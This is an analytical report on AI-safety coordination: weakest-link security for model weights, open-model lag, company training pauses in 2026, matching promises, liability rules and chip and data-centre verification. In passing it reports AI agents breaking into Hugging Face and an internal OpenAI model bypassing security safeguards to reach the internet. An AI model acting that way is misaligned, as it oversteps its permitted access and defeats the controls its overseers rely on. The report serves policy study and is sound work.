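*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. That is a reasonable objection to applying the principle everywhere, since societies often benefit when somebody ignores the consensus. The objection is weaker for model weights, because a mistaken release is permanent. The practical difficulty is greater, because companies also publish models to win customers and reputation. Many would therefore refuse to be bound by a vote of their rivals, and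 thieves would not take part in one.

### When the risks are linked

The formula treats each holder's risk as independent of the others'. If the only risk were a single event that released every model at once, the chance of a release would stay at 10 per cent however many holders there were. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which a shared event, such as an attack through software that all the holders use, has a 5 per cent chance of releasing every model. Each holder also has enough separate risk to bring its own total to 10 per cent.

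| Holders | Risks independent | Risks partly shared | Risks entirely shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 68% | 10% |

If each holder's risk stays the same, shared causes make at least one release less likely, and five simultaneous leaks of equal models do little more damage than one. But shared causes can also raise every holder's risk. An attacker who finds a flaw in widely used software can exploit it repeatedly. RAND's examples include the WannaCry attack, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. A developer that loses customers to an open rival may also decide to publish its own next model.

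Before any weights have leaked, a careful company's extra security has some value. If five holders each have an independent 10 per cent risk of a leak and one cuts its risk to 1 per cent, the chance of a release falls from 41 to 35 per cent. But if another holder is so careless that its own risk is 90 per cent, the chance of a release is 93 per cent, and the careful company's improvement lowers it by less than one percentage point. If the careless holder instead cut its risk to 10 per cent, the chance would fall to 41 per cent. The difference between the two improvements is even greater when a thief wants any one of the models, because he can attack the easiest target.

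A government that steals model weights may well keep them secret, in which case the theft only adds another holder who might leak them. A sixth holder raises the chance of release from 41 to 47 per cent.

### How long the leaders' restraint lasts

Developers that don't publish their weights can hold back a capability only until somebody else publishes an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that delay in May 2026 using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher.

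Epoch thinks these figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. Leading companies also sometimes keep their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because testers may run open models through outside providers that degrade them.

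AISI measured the lag on hacking skills in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

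The gap may not keep shrinking. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will match them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release, but judged it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In a later joint test by the two institutes, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the American leaders by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on hacking at six to seven months, using a different measure from AISI's.

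Others could catch up without stealing weights. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is about an eleventh of Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and scored only slightly higher.

If others keep publishing at this pace, even perfect security at the leading companies delays the public release of each new capability by only roughly four to seven months. AISI describes this as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems. The delay is useful, but much shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last.

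Persuading one publisher to stop would not add much delay either. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. If Moonshot had kept its weights private, the public would have been at most 84 days further behind on that measure. A much longer delay would require all the publishers near the front to hold back, which is the weakest-link problem.

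### Protecting the weights

Security still matters during the months when only a few companies have a capability. RAND interviewed about 30 experts and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, the ordinary protections of cloud providers |
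| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

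In mid-2024 RAND said reaching SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, and others thought no defence would seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on no more than a few dozen.

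Companies do not publish their security level, so it is hard to tell where they stand now. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If this one person's undated estimate is roughly right, most frontier companies could not reliably keep out a leading state's hackers. RAND estimates that the top states can each carry out more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the highest level into requirements for AI data centres.

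Companies have a commercial reason to protect weights that are expensive to produce, which probably explains their progress on the lower security levels. The higher levels slow research, and much of their benefit goes to the public. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing development, which becomes harder at each higher level.

The weakest-link rule suggests that careful companies or governments should help the least secure holder, just as the top developer in the three-developer example could compensate the low one. Shared security tools or public money might help a company that wants to protect its weights but can't afford to. They wouldn't stop a company from publishing its weights on purpose, and most known frontier Chinese models are open-weight.

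Securing the weights also fails to protect the ideas behind them. In a later report, RAND notes that algorithmic insights are harder to protect because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival with enough chips could use these insights to build an equally capable model without stealing the weights.

### The case for open release

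AISI warns about the risks of publishing weights but also lists several benefits. Users can run an open model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it, because no company can change or withdraw it. Open models can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, while AISI's closed comparison model cost $15.17. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes uses that a commercial provider might never have served, including speech models for the Māori language and a tool that East African farmers use to diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal.

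Published weights also help safety researchers. Some experiments require access to a model's weights, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team. The automated alignment agents that Chen and colleagues tested ran their experiments on small open models. Each published model therefore adds something to shared safety research, which roughly follows the summation rule.

Containment of a dangerous capability is a weakest-link good, so the first developer to publish a model with that capability ends containment for everyone. If an equally capable model is already public, containment has already failed and another release does little further harm. Releasing a small model for diagnosing crops is therefore a very different decision from releasing the world's best hacking model, and general arguments for "openness" tend to blur the two.

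Even at the frontier, a release only brings forward what somebody else would probably have published later. If an equally capable model would otherwise come out in three months, releasing one now gives researchers access three months sooner but leaves defenders three months less to prepare. This trade-off looks worse for hacking than for most other abilities, because attackers can use those three months to do damage that later repairs won't reverse.

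Defenders can use open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated and says that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

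Papadatos has the better argument about the most capable hacking models, at least while defenders can get access to a closed model first. Developers can give a hospital's security firm an account and close it if somebody misuses it, but they cannot take back published weights. His argument is much weaker for defenders whom the companies refuse access, or who cannot send them sensitive data.

Current rules mostly do not cover the holders of model weights who matter here. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models and apparently does not yet cover open ones. These reviews may make the leading companies more careful, but they cannot delay the public release of an equally capable model if a developer outside the framework is the first to release one.

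## Company pauses and minimum safety rules in 2026

During 2026 the leading AI companies repeatedly slowed their own work or promised to, although no law required it. Under the weakest-link rule, a company that holds back alone gains little, because a rival that carries on can undo most of the benefit. By the end of the year, some of them were asking for laws to bind every frontier developer.

### From a dropped pledge to a joint accord

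In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The earlier policy had already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them, as Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

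The first pauses followed OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models close to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had been involved in similar but less severe incidents, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

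On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*, but did not ask for a pause. Some signatories went further, among them Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down".

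Amodei set out a plan of his own on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

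Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The second and third steps need other parties. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

The agreement had limits. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Meta, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and companies sign it voluntarily. Meta could sign it without accepting the need for a general slowdown, which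 suggests that the accord did not require much of the companies.

OpenAI had by then delayed training its most powerful models again, because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November Anthropic said it would put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

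### Accidents, delays and the common good

OpenAI's pauses look like repairs after accidents, while Anthropic's November delay looks more like a voluntary contribution to everyone's safety. But where the weakest-link rule applies, as with leaks of model weights, repairs by the most careless company improve safety more than extra care by a cautious one.

OpenAI isn't necessarily the weakest link, because a company that reports its accidents may be safer than one that hides them or fails to notice them. Amodei argued that every frontier company should behave as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. If they all did, one company's accident would raise the minimum level of safety across the industry. A pause in which a company fixes only its own mistake helps much less if a rival has the same weakness.

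Unlike extra care, a delay postpones the first appearance of a dangerous capability. As with a compute cap, a leader that pauses alone delays it only until the next company catches up. The leader would also fall behind commercially, according to a developer's report summarised by Fudan University.

The safety and security work that Anthropic's delay makes time for may do more good than the delay itself. Dozens of engineers who used to work on capabilities have moved to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If Anthropic publishes its safety research, it adds to the total that all developers can use. Better security reduces the risk that model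 weights will leak from Anthropic, which is one of several places a leak could happen. Neither benefit depends on whether rivals also slow their training.

The delay is also partial, because smaller research runs continue, and Amodei admits that these will make up some of the lost time. He has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

Meanwhile, rivals kept releasing models. In August, around the time of OpenAI's first pause, Meta published an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and xAI released Grok 4.6. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, a few days after news of OpenAI's second pause. OpenAI itself began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, within a week of restarting its largest run. These dates are weak evidence that anybody took advantage of a pause, since companies finish training models some time before releasing them. They do show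 that a company can pause training without slowing its product releases for some time, so customers would notice little difference and the company might lose little.

Sources disagree about how much restraint hurts a company. Lotz reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged a competitive disadvantage. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises the objections that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for slowing it, and that the industry should not regulate itself. A Chinese-language UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, quotes a journalist who thinks slower development suits the laboratories because each new model costs more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day it announced its delay, but it also joined a major stock index and received a favourable broker rating that day, so the rise is weak evidence of the delay's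 effect.

If the leader loses little by pausing, the pause is weak evidence of public spirit. A small loss would also be good news, because the weakest-link remedies fail when companies lose a lot by holding back. It will be easier to judge how much Anthropic loses if it extends its delay while a close rival catches up.

### Promises to match

Altman's promise to match Anthropic is close to what theory recommends. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, study games in which players commit to reaction functions instead of actions. A reaction function is a rule that states what a player will do for every choice the others might make. Players could enforce these rules with smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold deposits and that nobody can change once they are running.

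In their weakest-link game each player invests an amount from 0 to H and receives

λ × (lowest investment) − (own investment),

where λ is greater than 1. Van Huyck's experiment corresponds to H = 6 and λ = 2. Suppose the lowest investment among the others is 4. A player who also invests 4 gets 2 × 4 − 4 = 4. Investing 5 gives 3, because the extra unit is wasted, and investing 3 also gives 3, because the player saves 1 but lowers the minimum and loses 2. Matching the lowest investment is therefore the best reply, whatever the others have chosen.

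Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that matching the minimum is the only rule that meets two further conditions. It does at least as well as following any common rule the others might adopt, and it treats situations alike if they give the player the same payoffs. When the gains from cooperating are small compared with the risk, no other rule does better against players who commit to invest more as others invest more. For H = 6, this requires λ to be below 1.2.

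The matching rule lets a cautious player promise high effort without the risk of providing it alone. In van Huyck's large groups, that risk drove everyone down to the lowest effort. But if all the players promise to match the lowest of the others, they keep their promises whether everyone invests 6 or everyone invests nothing. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of promises by the best outcome it allows, and they propose a central contract that calculates an outcome and carries it out. Companies that announce their promises in public have no such contract.

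One unconditional promise helps when there are two companies. If Anthropic commits to a safety level of 6 and OpenAI promises to match it, the only consistent outcome is 6 for both. If OpenAI and a third company each promise to match the lowest of the others, the outcome is no longer certain, because both could stay at 1 and say they were matching each other. They would do better to promise to match Anthropic in particular.

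Matching can also pull effort down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises both companies for promising outside evaluators employee-like access, but says the access they have given falls short, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. If one company restricts its evaluators' access, the other can do the same and still claim to have kept its promise. Anthropic's older clause about lowering safeguards was in effect the same kind of matching rule.

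Developers also differ in how far they will match one another. Promises alone would not lift the three developers in the earlier example above the low developer's 0.69. Gudmundsson and Hougaard avoid this problem by giving every player the same payoffs.

For remedies that add up, such as shared research, matching the lowest contribution would be too pessimistic. Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend matching the average of the others' contributions, rounded down. Suppose four companies can each contribute up to 6, and one contributes nothing. The other three start at 6, and each sees an average of (6 + 6 + 0) / 3 = 4. They drop to 4, then 2, 1 and finally 0. The free rider then has no contributions to benefit from, so it would have done better to contribute. If the three rounded up instead, a company could contribute 5 while the others stayed at 6, and gain a little by giving less than they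 do.

### When leaving pays

Unlike the players in these games, whose contracts carry out the agreed investments all at once, frontier developers can leave, or cheat for a while before anyone notices.

Suppose every company earns 6 a month while all are careful. A company that secretly cuts its testing earns 18 a month until its rivals notice and cut theirs, after which nobody earns anything. Over a year, a careful company earns 72, and a cheating company earns more than that if its rivals take over four months to notice and respond. A matching agreement therefore depends as much on quick detection as on generous promises. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace.

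If a company leaves openly and the remaining companies match only one another, the company that left can go on earning 18 a month, or 216 over the year. If they match outsiders too, the company that left gains only briefly, but its departure ends everyone else's restraint. Anthropic's February policy is closer to the second approach. It protects Anthropic from falling behind but lets a less careful competitor decide whether Anthropic pauses. Neither approach works if the first months of a lead bring a permanent advantage, because matching then comes too late.

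Deposits could make promises harder to break. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies would file plans in advance, stating which events would make them act and what they would do. A company might post a bond and forfeit it if it failed to act. The bond is a rough substitute for a smart contract deposit, because a smart contract can move money automatically but cannot verify whether a company has tested a model properly. Mengesha expects companies to resist because fixed triggers limit their freedom. He also cites climate experiments in which players preferred to cooperate, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold for catastrophe, which is also unknown for AI.

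Antitrust law, which forbids rivals to restrict output together, is another obstacle. Lawfare reports that a market-leading company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A writer there argues that uncertainty about the law discourages this kind of cooperation. OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A matching promise made in public carries less risk than a negotiated agreement, but it is vaguer. The critics collected in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop by itself. That criticism is fair to any company that would lose little by pausing alone, but it overlooks the legal risk of stopping together.

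Under its own policy, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. For a law covering all frontier developers, Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. A player in an assurance game would behave this way, doing a little alone and offering much more if others must do the same. But a leading company hoping to slow its competitors might make the same offer, so the difference does not settle Karpf's doubt.

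### Liability under each rule

With a legal minimum, developers do not have to trust a rival's promise. Varian compared two ways of holding developers responsible. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a court sets a required level of precaution, called the due-care standard, and a party that meets it owes nothing. Which rule works depends on how the parties' efforts combine.

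Under summation, Varian would make the party with the lowest cost of effort pay the others' losses if the system fails. In the three-developer example, costs are equal, so suppose the law chooses the top developer, which has 10 units at stake. If it must also pay the 7 that the other two would lose, it behaves as if all 17 were its own and raises its effort from 2.30 to 2.83, the best total. The other two know they will get their money back, so they do nothing. This does no harm under summation, because only the total matters.

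The same arrangement fails completely under the weakest-link rule. The low and middle developers are certain of compensation, so they have no reason to make any effort. The minimum effort is then zero, and nothing the top developer does can raise it.

Under best-shot, the middle developer in the earlier example could end up supplying 1.61 while the top developer supplied nothing. If the top developer has to compensate the others, the middle one no longer has a reason to work, and the top developer supplies 2.83 itself. Full compensation discourages effort by the other developers, which helps under best-shot but is disastrous under weakest-link.

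A fine paid to the state would avoid the problem of compensation. If each developer paid a fine equal to the losses of the other two, all three would behave as if they had 17 at stake. Under the weakest-link rule, though, any common effort from 0 to 2.83 would then be an equilibrium, so the developers might still do nothing. If they settled on 2.83, they would exceed the optimum of 1.73, because each would ignore what the extra effort cost the others.

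| Rule | Legal arrangement | What the developers supply | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | Top developer compensates the others | Top 2.83, others 0 | 0.94 |
| Best shot | Top developer compensates the others | Top 2.83, others 0 | 0.94 |
| Weakest link | Top developer compensates the others | 0 | 0 |
| Weakest link | Each developer pays a fine to the state | Any common level from 0 to 2.83 | 0 to 0.94 |
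| Weakest link | Due-care standard of 1.73 | 1.73 each | 0.82 |

Varian proves that a due-care standard set at the best level gives each party a reason to meet it when the others do. (His printed formula adds the liability payment where it should subtract it, but his next line treats the payment as a cost.) The low developer, for example, ends with −0.09 if it meets the standard of 1.73. If it falls just short, it becomes liable for the others' losses of 15, which at an 18 per cent chance of disaster costs it about 2.65 more, so it is better off complying.

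Varian says that the legal standard also gives all the parties a focal point, an obvious level for each to expect of the others, although many other equilibria remain because of the weakest-link rule. The experiments with large groups suggest that this matters, since the students in them had nothing to indicate which effort to expect.

The number of bad equilibria that remain depends on how courts treat causation. If all three developers do nothing and a disaster follows, each could argue that its own care would have made no difference because the other two were careless. If courts accept that argument, all three doing nothing is still an equilibrium. If courts make every careless developer pay, each would save money by meeting the standard even when the others did not, and with these numbers only the good equilibrium remains.

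### The developer that would rather leave

The low developer complies with the standard but would prefer the common effort of 0.69 that is possible without a law. Moving to a country without the standard would raise its payoff from −0.09 to 0.31.

Its departure would hurt the developers that stayed. They would still have to meet 1.73 to avoid liability, but safety would fall to the 0.69 that the company abroad supplies. The top developer would end with 3.27 and the middle one with 0.77, compared with 4.31 and 1.81 without the law. Under the weakest-link rule, a standard that drives out one developer can therefore be worse than no standard.

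The other two companies could easily afford to keep the low developer in by paying it the 0.39 it loses. Companies are unlikely to send money to a rival, but a government could tax all three and pay for the low developer's testing. It could also refuse market access to any company that does not meet the standard. The low developer would stay if losing American customers cost it more than 0.39, but this threat is weak against a developer that gives its models away.

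A slightly lower standard would also remove some of the resentment. At 1.59, the low developer's payoff is zero, the same as if nobody took any care, though it would still prefer 0.69. The three developers' joint payoff is 8.77 instead of 8.80. The standard does not have to be exact either, which is encouraging because no court or regulator knows the real numbers. If nobody leaves, any level between 0.69 and about 3.3 gives a higher joint payoff than the best outcome without a law.

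Liability also depends on a careless company being able to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the conditions under which liability leads firms to take the right amount of care. A firm is "judgment-proof" when its possible debts exceed its assets. In the three-developer example, the low developer will comply as long as it can be made to pay about 0.97, which is only half of its own stake. If it could pay no more than 0.5, it would cut its effort to 0.92.

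The problem is worse if safety is worth another 1,000 to the rest of society, because the best common level of effort then rises to 5.83. Meeting it would leave the low developer with a payoff of −3.83, so it would comply only if it could be made to pay about 123, more than sixty times its own stake. No company is likely to have enough money for liability alone to work in a very large disaster.

Trout proposes that the law require developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably with one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own. An insurer can refuse cover to a company that ignores its safety conditions. A single insurer would apply the same conditions to every developer, and the members of a mutual would pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to watch the weakest member. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though he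 says it did not fund the research. His proposal would not cover developers beyond the mandate's reach.

Amodei's position on liability is close to Varian's negligence rule. He says that AI companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that courts should divide responsibility according to fault. But he adds that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. This loses part of the advantage of a due-care standard, since a company that meets the legal minimum cannot be sure a court will find it careful enough. The uncertainty may be worth accepting if legislators are likely to set the minimum too low, but a legal standard demanding enough for courts to adopt would be better.

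### Who the minimum rules cover

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's definitions.

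Some capable developers fall below these thresholds. Epoch estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of the operations in California's threshold. Its rough estimate for GPT-5 is also below that threshold, but the law still covers a company that has trained any other model above it. A well-funded start-up with no product yet could train a model of the largest size and avoid the heavier duties until its revenue grew.

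A low threshold can cover companies that cannot build a dangerous model. These companies have no effect on the minimum, so testing rules would cost them money without improving safety. But computation is a poor sign of which companies are dangerous. A fixed threshold, like a fixed compute cap, loosens as algorithms improve, and it would eventually miss a developer that trains only efficient models. Revenue is a better guide to who can afford compliance than to who can cause harm.

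Under Amodei's outline of a federal law, an agency would decide which companies are close enough to the frontier to be covered, instead of the law setting fixed numbers. UA.News points out that this decision would determine whether start-ups and developers of open models had to comply. The agency could move the line as models improved, faster than a legislature could. But companies just above the line would press the agency to raise it.

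The outline has five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a rule that pace must depend on safeguards. Companies would assess risks before training a model, before using it internally and before selling it. OpenAI's proposal of the same day does not specify a role for government or consequences for companies that break the rules. Progressive members of Congress consider all of this too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

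Amodei would also let states set stricter rules than the federal law, which he wants to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Under the weakest-link rule, a stricter state gains little if the riskiest developer is elsewhere, unless that developer sells in the state and applies the state's rules everywhere. A company that trains one model for all its customers often has reason to do so. A strict law in one large market could then raise the minimum standard for every developer that wants to sell there.

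A company can still meet a legal minimum on paper. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 that is separate from the safety policy it uses. He doubts that anyone could write risk-report requirements that a determined company would find hard to game.

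## Methods for verifying compliance with AI agreements

A treaty or a promise to match a rival is worth little without compliance verification, which means checking whether the other side is keeping its commitments. The company employees who asked Washington in July 2026 for tools to pace AI development were largely asking for such verification. It seems at first to be a best-shot good, because a working method has to be invented only once.

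### Proofs about software

Blomquist and colleagues give a different kind of verification, formal verification, as an example of a best-shot good. Someone must first state exactly which property to prove, for instance that a program never opens a file without permission. The proof then covers every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. If one team found a way to do this for large AI models, others could use it without trusting the inventors, because they could check the proofs with their own software. The hard part is stating the property exactly, since nobody knows how to write "does not deceive people" as a formula.

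Treaty proposals need compliance verification that works even when a party may be trying to cheat. An American inspector could not verify a Chinese data centre's compliance from a proof alone, even a perfect one, because the proof covers one particular program and the inspector would still need to know that the centre was running that program and nothing else.

### What an inspector has to establish

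*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) splits verification into three parts. Governments have to bring newly made chips into monitored sites, make sure those sites follow the rules, and find any hidden chips.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to verifying rules about what data centres compute. A data centre may hold model weights, customers' data and military work, so an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also see information that must stay secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could not yet verify such rules, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI in weapons.

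The rule also has to be specific enough to check, which "develop AI responsibly" is not. Amodo, a British engineering company that builds verification equipment, gives better examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, such as a claim that certain chips only run finished models and never train new ones.

### Counting chips and sites

Investigators can already find out who owns most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest with further work, but the roughly one million left unaccounted for would still be enough for a hundred secret clusters of 10,000 chips each.

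Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. The data centres that Epoch had located held only 15 per cent of the chips, although it was looking only for very large data centres.

Satellite images can reveal a large data center by its cooling equipment. A data center's size is usually given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its computing power.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
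|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers, rare on a building this small |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their figure of 10,000 is based on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they would not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 if the owner is deliberately hiding it.

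The limit matters because the cluster needed to cheat is shrinking. By the earlier estimates, a 90-day run that reached today's frontier would take about 13,000 chips now, fewer than 10,000 within a few months, and about 4,300 in a year.

Tracking new chips as they leave the factory would make verification much easier. If no new chip could reach a hidden site, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Any chips they missed would matter less each year as they aged, although reductions in the computing power needed for training would counteract this.

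*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that governments use existing export controls on AI chips to test the checks that a broader agreement would need. One established check is a live video tour of a data centre in which the auditor directs the camera, though this is fairly intrusive. Another established check is to compare a buyer's stated use for its chips with its line of business. This isn't intrusive, but a competent smuggler would presumably have a plausible explanation prepared.

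### Features built into chips

Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from other parties while the chip processes it. The chip can also produce signed evidence of which code it ran. An inspector could use that evidence to confirm that a site ran an approved program, without seeing the data.

Chip makers could go further and add features designed for treaties. Harack and colleagues expect this to take several years, because makers would have to design the new chips and then sell enough to replace a meaningful share of those in use. The work might need the active help of Nvidia and Huawei.

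The two governments would also have to trust the result. Nobody can inspect all of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China could not be sure that an American chip had no hidden circuit for spying or sabotage. The United States would have the same worry about a Huawei chip. This method gives a rival more reason than any other to reject a tool that the other side built.

### Monitoring data-centre networks

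Equipment outside the chips is easier to inspect, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install it in as little as several months. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device of this kind in detail. It would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and work as follows:

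1. The device overwrites the spare fields in each packet of data and sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that the owner can't hide messages in the formatting or the timing.
2. It calculates a hash of the contents, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the data. The inspecting state receives only the hashes.
3. The owner keeps the original data.
4. Later the inspecting state picks some hashes, and the owner has to send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there check it against the hashes and the rules without showing it to the inspectors.

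Each government supplies the parts of the device it relies on and watches the other's through optical splitters, which copy the light in a cable, so the two sides don't have to trust any processor in common. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can steer the outcome.

The number of checks depends on how small a lie the inspectors want to catch and not on how much the data centre computes. If the owner misreports a fraction p of its records, k random checks catch at least one with probability

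1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 0.1 per cent of the data is misreported, 3,200 checks give inspectors a 96 per cent chance of detecting it. For the same chance of detecting 0.01 per cent misreporting, they would need about 32,000 checks.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built a demonstration device, but they expect one to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than labour.

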